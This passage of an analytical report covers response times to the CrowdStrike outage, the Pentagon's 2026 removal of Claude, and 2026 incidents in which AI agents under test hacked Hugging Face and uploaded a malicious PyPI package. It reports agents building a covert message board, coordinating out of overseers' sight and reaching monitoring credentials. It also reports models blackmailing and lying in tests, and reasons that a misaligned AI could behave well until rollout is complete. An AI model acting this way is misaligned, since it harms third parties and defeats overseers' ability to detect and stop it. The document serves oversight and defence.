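| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair methods |
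| 25 July, 00:00 | More than 97% of the usual number of Windows sensors are online |
| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% are online, which is within normal weekly variation |

*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (Microsoft, 2024) puts the number of affected Windows machines at 8.5 million. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those affected ran critical services. Geller (2026), reporting for Cybersecurity Dive, lists airlines, banks, hospitals, stock markets, government agencies and emergency services among those affected, and puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. Airlines around the world cancelled 5,078 flights on the day of the outage, or 4.6% of those scheduled.

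On the same day, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported delayed and cancelled procedures and outages at some local emergency call centres. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, a study that monitored hospitals' internet services from outside, found disruptions at 759 US hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, patients directly used or depended on 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services. The researchers could see only that services had stopped responding during the outage, so some may have failed for unrelated reasons.

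### Minutes of harm and days of repair

CrowdStrike noticed the problem, found the cause and withdrew the file in 78 minutes, which is fast for any organisation. But a machine that had received the file crashed the next time Windows reported a message between programs, probably within moments, so the withdrawal protected only machines that had not yet received it. The file went out at midnight US Eastern time, when many office computers on the east coast were presumably switched off. A release at midday might have crashed many more.

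Repair took far longer. From the withdrawal to the 97% mark was 5 days, 18 hours and 33 minutes, or 8,313 minutes. Getting to 99% took 15,513 minutes. Dividing each by the 78 minutes in which the file did its damage gives

8,313 ÷ 78 ≈ 107 and 15,513 ÷ 78 ≈ 199.

So repair took roughly 100 to 200 times as long as the harm. Many machines were back within hours, but the percentages probably overstate the recovery because they count all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If Falcon ran on a hypothetical 20 million Windows machines, the missing 3% would be 600,000 computers, or about 7% of those that had crashed.

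Recovery was slow mainly because a crashed machine often couldn't download the corrected file. CrowdStrike had designed its sensor to load early in startup, so the machine would crash again before it could fetch the file. Restarting several times sometimes worked, especially on a wired connection. Otherwise, somebody had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person might also need to enter a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too.

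A faulty file can be sent to a million machines as easily as to one, but manual repair takes more work for every extra machine. If each repair took 15 minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration, fixing all 8.5 million machines by hand would have taken more than 2 million hours. Criminals also sent out a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software.

Organisations hit by the same file also recovered at very different speeds. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights and did not return to normal until 25 July, while other large American airlines recovered quickly. Some Indian airlines wrote boarding passes by hand. People who didn't use the product fared best. Mac and Linux machines kept working, and China, which had tried to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, had little disruption.

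This was a correlated failure of the kind Christiano worries about, but a mild one, because enough other machines still worked for people to organise the repairs. The crashes were also obvious, and no adversary was obstructing the repairs. A misaligned AI with the same access might keep the machines running and do its harm quietly, and people would probably take much longer than 78 minutes to notice.

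### Volt Typhoon had to break in

Deep access to other people's computers is normally hard to get. In February 2024, five months before the outage, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other partners issued *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory about a group of Chinese state hackers called Volt Typhoon. The agencies had found the group inside the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, where in some cases it had kept access for "at least five years". They concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war.

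Volt Typhoon studied each organisation before breaking in and stealing passwords, then returned over the years to check that the passwords still worked. It did very little once inside, and it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours to avoid suspicion. CrowdStrike needed none of this to get access, because its customers had paid for Falcon and installed it themselves.

A break-in should give defenders an extra chance to catch an intruder, but some defenders missed Volt Typhoon for five years, about nine times the average discovery time in Farhang and Grossklags's data. So the warning that prior deployment takes away may not have been worth much, at least against a patient intruder on a computer network. Volt Typhoon's method also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because defenders who find the group can remove it without losing anything they need, whereas customers who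 removed Falcon would have lost their protection.

### Putting an interval back

CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release its detection rules in stages, as it already did with code. A new rule now goes first to a small test group, then to a series of larger groups. After each step, the company waits and collects data from the machines, and it withdraws the rule if something goes wrong. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, told a congressional subcommittee that this lets the company roll back changes "before affecting a wider population", according to SecurityWeek.

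A staged release creates an artificial approach phase. CrowdStrike could still reach every machine within minutes, but it deliberately updates a few first so that the company can find a fault while there is time to protect the rest. The wait between stages restores some of the travel time T that prior deployment removed. This works if each wait is longer than the company needs to notice a problem and stop the release.

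If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines, waited two hours before sending it to the rest, and reacted in the same 78 minutes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It might have reacted more slowly with fewer customers complaining, but it would have seen in its own data that thousands of sensors had stopped reporting.

The first group also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, a test group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including a machine that crashes. A group of 50,000 would almost certainly include at least one. The early groups also need to resemble the rest of the machines, since a fault that affects only hospital equipment won't appear on a software company's laptops.

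A staged release leaves customers in the later rings without a new rule's protection for longer, which gives attackers more time to target them. CrowdStrike had made these rules quick to release so that it could respond to new attacks.

### What had changed by 2026

CrowdStrike fixed the miscount within weeks and gave customers more control over updates. By July 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers could set different schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or hold a system at a chosen version. The company had also changed the sensor to detect when a machine kept crashing and move it into a safe mode without human help. That deals with the slowest part of the 2024 recovery, which was getting a person to each machine.

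Microsoft announced that security firms in its partner programme would have to release all product updates gradually, to successive groups of machines, and monitor the results. It also built Quick Machine Recovery, a tool for remotely repairing machines that can't start properly. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* reported the tool's general release for Windows 11.

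Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longer. A program outside the kernel can fail without crashing the computer, but malware can attack it more easily. Geller reported in March 2026 that the work could take years and would probably end with some software inside the kernel and some outside. Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that a platform for running security products outside the kernel was ready for general use on Windows 11. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in the first quarter of 2027, but describes it as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection, so Falcon will evidently keep some kernel access.

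### A fault that waits

The code behind the crash had gone through a staged release. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released the sensor version with the miscount to its staff and to early adopters, and it caused no trouble. That version was then on customers' machines for 142 days before the July file triggered the crash. The staged release missed the flaw because the flaw did no harm until a particular rule arrived. Staging the July file as well would very probably have caught the problem, because the crashes began almost at once.

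The quiet months made CrowdStrike less careful, and the guards at Breda had relaxed for much the same reason. The company says it released the July file partly because it trusted its checking program and partly because the earlier rules had worked.

A misaligned AI that behaved well until people had installed it everywhere would defeat staging completely. The condition for defence was T + A − D > R. If the system gives no sign during the rollout, defenders can't notice anything until T has passed. Call the time from its first bad act to its discovery d, so that the detection time D is T + d. The condition becomes

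T + A − (T + d) > R, or A − d > R.

The result no longer depends on T, so a year-long rollout gives no more protection than an hour-long one. The same would be true of anything that ran the system, including robots whose maker can change them with a software update.

The system would have to judge correctly when the rollout was complete, though, and its owners could make that harder by hiding the schedule from it and permanently excluding some machines. If copies in different places reached different judgments, some might turn against their owners early and expose the others, much as a canary group reveals an ordinary fault. Such early warning is less likely if the copies all wait for a public event, such as the start of a war.

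Owners can also keep using older versions, as CrowdStrike's customers could by staying one or two versions behind. This protects them against a recently introduced flaw, but if a flaw goes unnoticed for two more releases, all three versions will contain it. Running another company's product on some machines is safer if the two products don't share the flaw, but it costs more and requires learning to run both.

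## AI models inside the US military, and an attempt to remove one

CrowdStrike's customers gave one program deep access to their computers for protection. The US Department of Defense has likewise been bringing commercial AI models onto its networks because it wants the work they do. In 2026, during a war, the department tried to remove one of them.

### Who uses the models, and for what

In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a June memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reported over 1.3 million users. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million later that month. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about half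 a million seemed to use generative AI almost every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). In early 2025, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at all.

These counts are not very firm. A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* a weekly count higher than the supposed all-time total of 1.7 million. Officials were probably counting different things.

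Much of this use is office work, such as drafting reports to Congress. The platform began with Google's Gemini, and at the end of August the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Staff had also built 100,000 agents by April. Agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, these ones are authorised to work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

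*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) includes a less impressive account from one official, who couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. The official reported getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Offices may differ in what they allow, or many of the 100,000 agents may do very little.

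The military also runs models on classified networks. Its Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, has more than 100,000 users. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude embedded in it, used classified data to identify and rank targets in real time during the 2026 operations in Iran. The military said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

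A bad paragraph in a report to Congress does harm only if people read it, believe it and act on it, which usually takes weeks. Somebody also has to approve a bad entry on a target list, but people could die soon afterwards. An AI agent with authority to send orders or change records could do harm without a person acting on its output. Most of the military uses that journalists have described are drafting or search, including the National Security Agency's reported use of AI to look for vulnerabilities in computer systems. But the public hears little about classified work, so AI may be acting directly more often than journalists have reported.

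### The model as an insider

Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI model on a classified network is an insider risk, just as an employee is. It has authorised access to documents and to staff with security clearances, and it may gain a "special understanding" of an agency's weak points that an outsider would lack.

Their human examples include Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state. Another example, Terry Childs, is closer to the problem of removing an embedded AI because his employer depended on access that he held. Childs was the main engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, and he denied the city administrative control of parts of it.

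The evidence that models would misuse their access comes mostly from experiments. In tests, models have tried to report their users to outsiders, blackmail people, sabotage tasks and copy themselves to other machines. Some have covertly used forbidden tools or lied to the people overseeing them, which would make other misbehaviour harder to detect. Pistillo and colleagues also count mistakes as insider risk, such as a model accidentally revealing a secret, because the official definition covers carelessness.

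They add that a model that misbehaves in a test designed to provoke misbehaviour will not necessarily misbehave in use. They do mention occasional odd behaviour in ordinary use. They wrote this before several developers disclosed that their agents had reached real systems during tests.

Tests can mislead in the other direction too, by missing a rare fault that turns up regularly in a system this widely used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something harmful once in ten million requests. A laboratory that runs 10,000 tests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If half a million people each make ten requests a day, it will happen about once every two days.

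The memo's conclusion that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people seems too strong. Investigators who vet employees look at things like debts and foreign contacts, which a model doesn't have, but they can't test copies of an employee as they can with a model. On the other hand, Hanssen was one man, while a flawed model could be in use in thousands of offices.

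The memo is more convincing about a gap in the rules. Most insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the offices that monitor employees may have no duty to monitor models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in conditions like those they will work in, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. They also want agencies to define in advance what behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access. Officials would then have some of the decisions already made before an emergency, when they may be frightened or unwilling to lose a useful system. A badly chosen rule would cause false alarms, though these would do less harm than the fifth-column scares of 1940.

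### Measuring how deep a deployment goes

The number of users shows how widely a model has spread but not what it could do if it turned against them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in Apollo's *Loss of Control Playbook*, suggest looking at three things:

- **Deployment context** is the job people give an AI system and the environment in which it works.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as a database or a vehicle.
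- **Permissions** are what people authorise the system to do with those resources.

They chose these because researchers still understand a model's capabilities and inclinations poorly, whereas an organisation can check what it has connected a model to. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also considers such environmental factors. For example, an email account is an affordance, and a model might have permission to read messages in it but not to send any. How the organisation enforces that limit also matters, because a model can ignore a written instruction not to send email but can't easily get past an account with no sending function.

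The table applies the measure to GenAI.mil and Maven. For comparison, it also includes an invented logistics agent with much wider permissions than public reports describe for either system.

| | GenAI.mil | Maven, with Claude | Invented logistics agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployment context** | Mostly office work across the department | Choosing and ranking targets in a war | Supplying fuel and spare parts to bases |
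| **Affordances** | Users' attention, and sensitive unclassified data | Large amounts of classified data, and the attention of people planning strikes | Stock records, orders and delivery schedules |
| **Permissions** | Drafts and answers; unclear for agents | Recommends targets, with people making the final decisions | Places and cancels orders without approval |
| **How harm would happen** | Somebody acts on bad advice, or data leaks | Somebody approves a bad target | The agent cancels a delivery |

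By this measure, Maven is more deeply deployed than GenAI.mil, although GenAI.mil has about 17 times as many users. The logistics agent does not work with weapons, but it could do harm with less human involvement than Maven could.

The *Playbook* recommends giving a system only the affordances and permissions it needs for its task. The logistics agent needs to see stock levels and propose orders. If it could also cancel deliveries and edit the stock records, it could let a base run short of fuel while the records still showed full tanks, and nobody would notice until the pumps ran dry. Either permission alone would be much less dangerous. If a separate system kept the records, the shortage would show up in them within a day or so. Restricting permissions can therefore both limit the damage and shorten the time to detect a problem (D in the earlier inequality).

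Robots complicate this measure. RAND has raised the possibility that one software update could turn robots hostile. The update would change how a robot uses its affordances, such as its motors and whatever it carries, without changing the affordances themselves. If the robot installs any update from its maker, an update could remove limits that exist only in software. The important permission is then the ability to send updates, which an AI system that writes the maker's code might have. An army could require its own approval for each update and fit each robot with a power switch that the software can't override. Such switches would work well for ten robots in a warehouse, but they would be harder to use across a large fleet because somebody would have to reach every machine, as technicians had to reach the computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed.

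Stix and colleagues define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which AI systems already have, or could get for themselves, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if triggered by misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They think economic and strategic pressure will probably bring society to this state eventually unless it is carefully managed, and that society is then very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely. They don't estimate the size of the risk. Because they doubt that anyone can rule out every trigger, they want emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Their argument implies that deep deployment matters even if alignment will probably go well, because a faulty model with the same permissions could also do serious damage.

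### The order to remove Claude

The US Department of Defense began using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused.

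The table counts days from the public announcement. The dates of the department's orders come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announces that he is designating the company a supply-chain risk. |
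| 6 March | 7 | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove the products within 180 days. |
| 17 March | 18 | The department's AI chief says it will take more than a month to start moving off the products in use in Iran. |
| 26 March | 27 | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic at an early stage of its case there. |
| 8 April | 40 | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a second designation. |
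| 27 August | 181 | The California judge sets aside the designation in her case. |
| 10 September | 195 | A senior official says about 90% of the move on classified systems is complete. |
| 25 September | 210 | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one. |
| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools. |
| 13 October | 228 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

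According to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, Hegseth's announcement took effect "immediately" for contractors, but he also said that Anthropic would continue to supply the department. Claude therefore continued to help choose targets in Iran after the government had declared Anthropic a danger to national security. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model in April despite the blacklisting.

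Anthropic had to litigate in two courts because the government had used two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that this court found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

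The Washington judges were more sympathetic to the government. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In September two of the three held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration as a national-security risk. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), but by 20 November it had not decided whether to do so.

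### The maker's influence over its model

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital product. A model depends on its maker more than most equipment does, because the maker's training shapes what the model will refuse to do. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

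At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had also said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Changing suppliers addresses distrust of Anthropic, but the OpenAI and xAI models that took over Claude's work are black boxes too. The change also didn't fully free the department from suppliers' conditions. OpenAI signed an agreement for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting and, according to Scientific American, soon added the kind of surveillance limits Anthropic had wanted.

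A maker's influence can also help defenders, who may need the maker to find a fault or switch off copies. But on an isolated classified network, the maker probably couldn't see what the model was doing or stop it, so the department would have to do both. A military therefore needs more expertise of its own for emergencies as it increases its protections against its supplier.

### Seven months to replace, and how long to stop?

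The department's deadline was 2 September, and eight days later about a tenth of the work on classified systems remained. Removal took about seven months. The work on Maven, the most sensitive-sounding part, had finished "months ago", according to Emil Michael, the official in charge of the move, who spoke to reporters on 10 September.

In the earlier inequality, almost all of this counts as time to act. Both sides knew the contract terms in dispute, so nobody had to identify the problem, and Hegseth made his formal decision on 3 March, only a week after his ultimatum. The department then had to make other models work on its classified networks without interrupting a war.

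But the seven months were the time it took to replace Claude. The department could presumably have cut off access within hours or days if it had been willing to manage without the model, and officials would have had a strong reason to do so if they had believed Claude was about to cause a disaster. They judged the risk tolerable for another half-year, much as Siraj ud-Daulah kept Mir Jafar in his army because he thought he needed him for the coming battle.

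Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", though he was worried that a supplier might fall behind its competitors. The department now uses several models, so it could probably move work off one much faster. In the invented example of a three-day attack, a tested substitute would help mainly by making officials willing to switch off the suspect model at once, though it would help less if it had the same flaw.

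Michael also said the move had "been great" and that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reports that Palantir's technology chief also denied any harm to operations, and notes that he was speaking as a military contractor. Both men had reason to play down any trouble. Even so, the department did remove an embedded model during a war, which counts against the claim in MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* that shutting down useful AI is a "fabricated option". But the case also supports the essay, because the department has not tried doing the work without AI. It replaced Claude with other AI and gave far more people access to AI in the same months.

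The dispute was between people, so it didn't test the hardest parts of removing a misaligned AI. Anthropic resisted openly, through the courts, and there is no sign that Claude did anything to avoid being removed. A misaligned model might hide copies of itself or give officials reasons to delay. It might also look so harmless that nobody ordered its removal. The officials in 2026 also knew which product to remove. After an unexplained failure, they might first have to work out which of several models was responsible.

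### Is the military adopting AI slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to hand over important work to AI much more gradually than scenarios in which AI runs everything suggest. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing organisations to rely on those products. They argue that the last stage can take decades, and is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because people first want to see a system work reliably on less important tasks.

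They also warn against reading too much into the number of users. They cite a survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that this use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The figures for GenAI.mil fit that warning fairly well. About 57% of personnel had used the platform by September, but only about 17% were using generative AI almost daily. The official who couldn't connect it to an inbox was working in an organisation that had bought the technology but not yet reorganised its work around it. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in September that the department was still looking at how to integrate agents. He was frightened that "AI is getting put into everything", but mainly because he expected a shortage of computing power.

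Maven fits much less well. The military began using Claude in 2024, and by early 2026, about two years later, the model was helping to select targets in a war, where mistakes can kill people. The number of people in the department using generative AI grew about twentyfold between early 2025 and September 2026, and the department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes.

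Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that their essay explicitly leaves out military AI because so much of it is classified and it has dynamics of its own. That protects their general argument but leaves a large exception, since an attacker with deep access to an army would not need hospitals and banks to have adopted AI quickly. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they and several AI 2027 writers agree, including that AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems. This is a recommendation as well as a forecast, and a government can ignore the recommendation.

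They could also say that people still supervise Maven. The protection this gives depends on how carefully those people check each recommendation. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 officers each spend eight hours reviewing them. Each target gets 9.6 minutes. If the system improves and proposes 3,000 a day to the same staff, each target gets 3.2 minutes. The system's formal permissions haven't changed, and an officer still approves every strike, but a flawed recommendation is more likely to get through.

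## AI agents that reached real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, four AI developers had to find out for themselves that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The Pentagon, by contrast, had known from the first day which model it wanted to remove and why. The developers' disclosures give enough dates to estimate how long they took to notice and, in one case, how long it then took to stop the model.

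In all of these incidents, the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, not attempting a takeover. Most of the tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic's September report on its four cases, found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence about what they were attacking, and took harmful actions to finish the exercise. Google does not consider its own cases misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

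### How long each developer took to notice

Eight of the incidents (four at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta) happened in test environments run by one outside company, Irregular, which had left internet access open by mistake. OpenAI's models found their own way out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

| Developer and model | Happened | Noticed | Who noticed | Made public |
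|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, searching old records | 9 September |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later, exact date unknown | 24 July | Anthropic, searching old records | 30 July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April or later, exact date unknown | 24 July | Anthropic, searching old records | 30 July |
| Anthropic, unreleased research model | April or later, exact date unknown | 24 July | Anthropic, searching old records | 30 July |
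| Google, unnamed Gemini model (three incidents) | May | Late July, as far as is known | Irregular, which told Google | 18 September |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown | Unknown, probably late July | Unknown, possibly Irregular | 5 August |
| OpenAI, mainly an unreleased research model | Internet access from 26 May, attack on Hugging Face from 11 July | 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring; Hugging Face had already noticed the attack on itself | 21 July |

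According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It stopped its hacking tests the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days.

The search missed a fourth incident because it skipped some of the runs that had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting records for METR to examine. By then the incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months, about as long as the 198 days that ordinary intrusions lasted on average in Farhang and Grossklags's data. A later scan of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

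Unlike most victims of hacking, Anthropic had a full record of what the intruder did, including its written reasoning. Finding the evidence for the first three incidents took a day once somebody looked. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally checked only a sample of such records, after the tests were over.

The two attacked organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site where programmers share and download Python code, and PyPI's automated security systems removed it in less than an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had already installed it. PyPI apparently didn't know who was responsible. Anthropic had the records that would have identified the source, but didn't know that anything had happened.

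Anthropic would have had time to step in if somebody had been reading the log as the model worked. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 settled on its plan by about its 70th action and published the package at about its 1,400th, out of 1,881. If the actions took roughly equal time, at least seven hours passed in between. That period was something like an approach phase, and the log contained evidence of it.

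Less is known about the other two developers. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed its incidents seven or eight weeks later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google has not named the companies or the model, but says Gemini stopped each time once it identified the target as real. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular attributes Meta's incident to the same fault that Anthropic had just disclosed. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questions whether Meta could detect such behaviour as it happened.

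OpenAI's announcement led to most of these discoveries. It prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, about when Irregular was notifying the other developers. If OpenAI had waited as long as Google did, the rest might have stayed hidden until the autumn.

### What OpenAI saw and missed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents in training first got unintended internet access on 26 May. In late May, an internal team noticed some of this access and an agent using shared software as a message board. But the leaders who handled an outage of that software in early July did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the faults they had found, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet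 access.

On 11 July the agents ran their first commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had high-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but the company did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged an anomaly on its own network, and staff connected the two incidents on 20 July.

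OpenAI therefore raised the alarm 54 days after its agents first got online and eight days after they entered Hugging Face. Under the earlier inequality, Hugging Face's response window was negative by about a week. The company could replace its stolen passwords but could not undo the copying of its private data.

The agents also had an approach phase, which lasted 46 days, from 26 May to 11 July. People at OpenAI saw part of it but misjudged what it meant, as the Admiralty did with the German ships in 1940. Sandia's rule is that an unassessed alarm doesn't count as detection, and by that rule OpenAI hardly detected the approach.

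Hugging Face noticed the agents within five days, sooner than OpenAI did, although it had never dealt with them before. That fits the argument that an attacker who starts inside is harder to spot, since OpenAI expected its own agents to be busy on its network. But the agents also did far more damage at Hugging Face, which would have made them easier to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. At OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security-monitoring tool. An agent trying to avoid discovery might have used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

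OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family and shut it down. So stopping the models took up to ten days, even though they ran on OpenAI's own computers.

These agents stayed less closely on task than Anthropic's models. They were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some put their own exercise aside to gather access that might help the group. They were still trying to cheat on a test, and 93% of the exercises they discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But this was a small case of the spontaneous cooperation between AI systems that Christiano and Karnofsky worry about, and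 it went on for weeks before the people in charge understood it.

### Two pauses and a 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this, its largest planned training run and much of its work on Astra were still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, though the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not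 a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for the second time from 20 September to 1 October. A research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. This was the same kind of failure as in May, and it came about a month after OpenAI described its new defences against it. This time, OpenAI halted the work before anything like the Hugging Face attack happened.

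The November document also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is much faster than the ten days it took in July, but the 35 seconds don't include the time needed for monitoring to detect the problem and for people to decide that it is real and serious enough to justify stopping the job.

In August OpenAI said it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If those targets still applied in November, the whole response would take

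30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 60 minutes 35 seconds.

The halt would take about 1% of that, and the total excludes the time monitoring takes to detect the problem. In July, detection was by far the longest part. With the same halt system and the same alert on 19 July, OpenAI might have avoided most of the ten days it spent shutting down, but the agents would still have been inside Hugging Face for eight days.

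OpenAI has also tried to remove the human decision in one case, the training of its frontier models. It now trains them without live internet access, and a job halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic halt could have cut the 54 days to minutes. It works because a sealed training job has no legitimate reason to be online, whereas a company's deployed agent often needs the internet. In a separate test that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet and took unauthorised actions there, so an alarm for internet access would not have helped.

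A halt system is more reliable than telling the model to stop, because it cuts off the model's output whether or not the model cooperates. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and added a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A halt system works only if the developer controls the computer running the model, so it would not stop copies running elsewhere.

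### What Anthropic's monitoring would have caught

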